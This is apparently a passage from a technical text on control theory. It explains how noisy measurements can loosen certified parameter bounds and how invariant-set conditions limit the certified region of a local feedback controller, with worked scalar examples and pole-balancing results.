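An extra measurement can weaken what the data certify. *Active Informativity* (Wang, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the next input so that a certified quantity, such as Li and colleagues' tolerance, does not get worse. For example, suppose that y = θw + noise and that the squared noise values sum to at most 0.01 times the number of measurements. A measurement with w = 1 and y = 0.5 limits θ to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. A second measurement with w = 0 and y = 0 contains no information about θ but raises the total noise allowance to 0.02, which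 widens the range to between 0.36 and 0.64. This widening cannot happen without noise.

### How far the certified region reaches

A nonlinear plant adds a further source of looseness, since a certificate may be exact at the equilibrium and still cover too small a region. Abuduweili and Liu's result on invariant sets says how far the local controller u = −Kx can safely operate. For a plant with one state, it guarantees convergence from every |x| < r if

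|m| + η + ½Lr ≤ 1

where m is the fitted multiplier, η bounds its error, and L bounds the second derivative of the closed loop.

Their scalar plant with u = −0.703x follows x(k+1) = 0.397x(k) + 0.2x(k)². If both constants are exact, then η = 0 and L = 0.4, which gives r = 3.02. No larger symmetric interval would work, because the plant has another equilibrium at x = 3.02. A safety factor of 2 on the curvature, like the one Abuduweili and Liu use in some estimates, reduces the radius to 1.51. Adding a slope uncertainty of 0.3 reduces it to 0.76. The actual region of attraction extends to −5.0 on the negative side, which a symmetric interval cannot include.

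In simulations of a cart swinging a pole upright, 6,982 runs entered the estimated safe sets, and all of them then converged without violating a limit. This is evidence that the sets are safe, but behavior inside the sets cannot show how much larger they could have been.

A purely local certificate also cannot distinguish controllers that work over very different ranges. For two poles on a cart, the TIK controller initially recovered from tilts of up to 0.06 radians. After further training on simulated runs, it recovered from up to 0.15 radians, matching an LQR controller designed from the simulator's exact derivatives. For the double pendulum, the range grew from 0.40 to 1.50 radians. This training did not change the feedback slopes at the target, so every test based on them gave the same result before and after.
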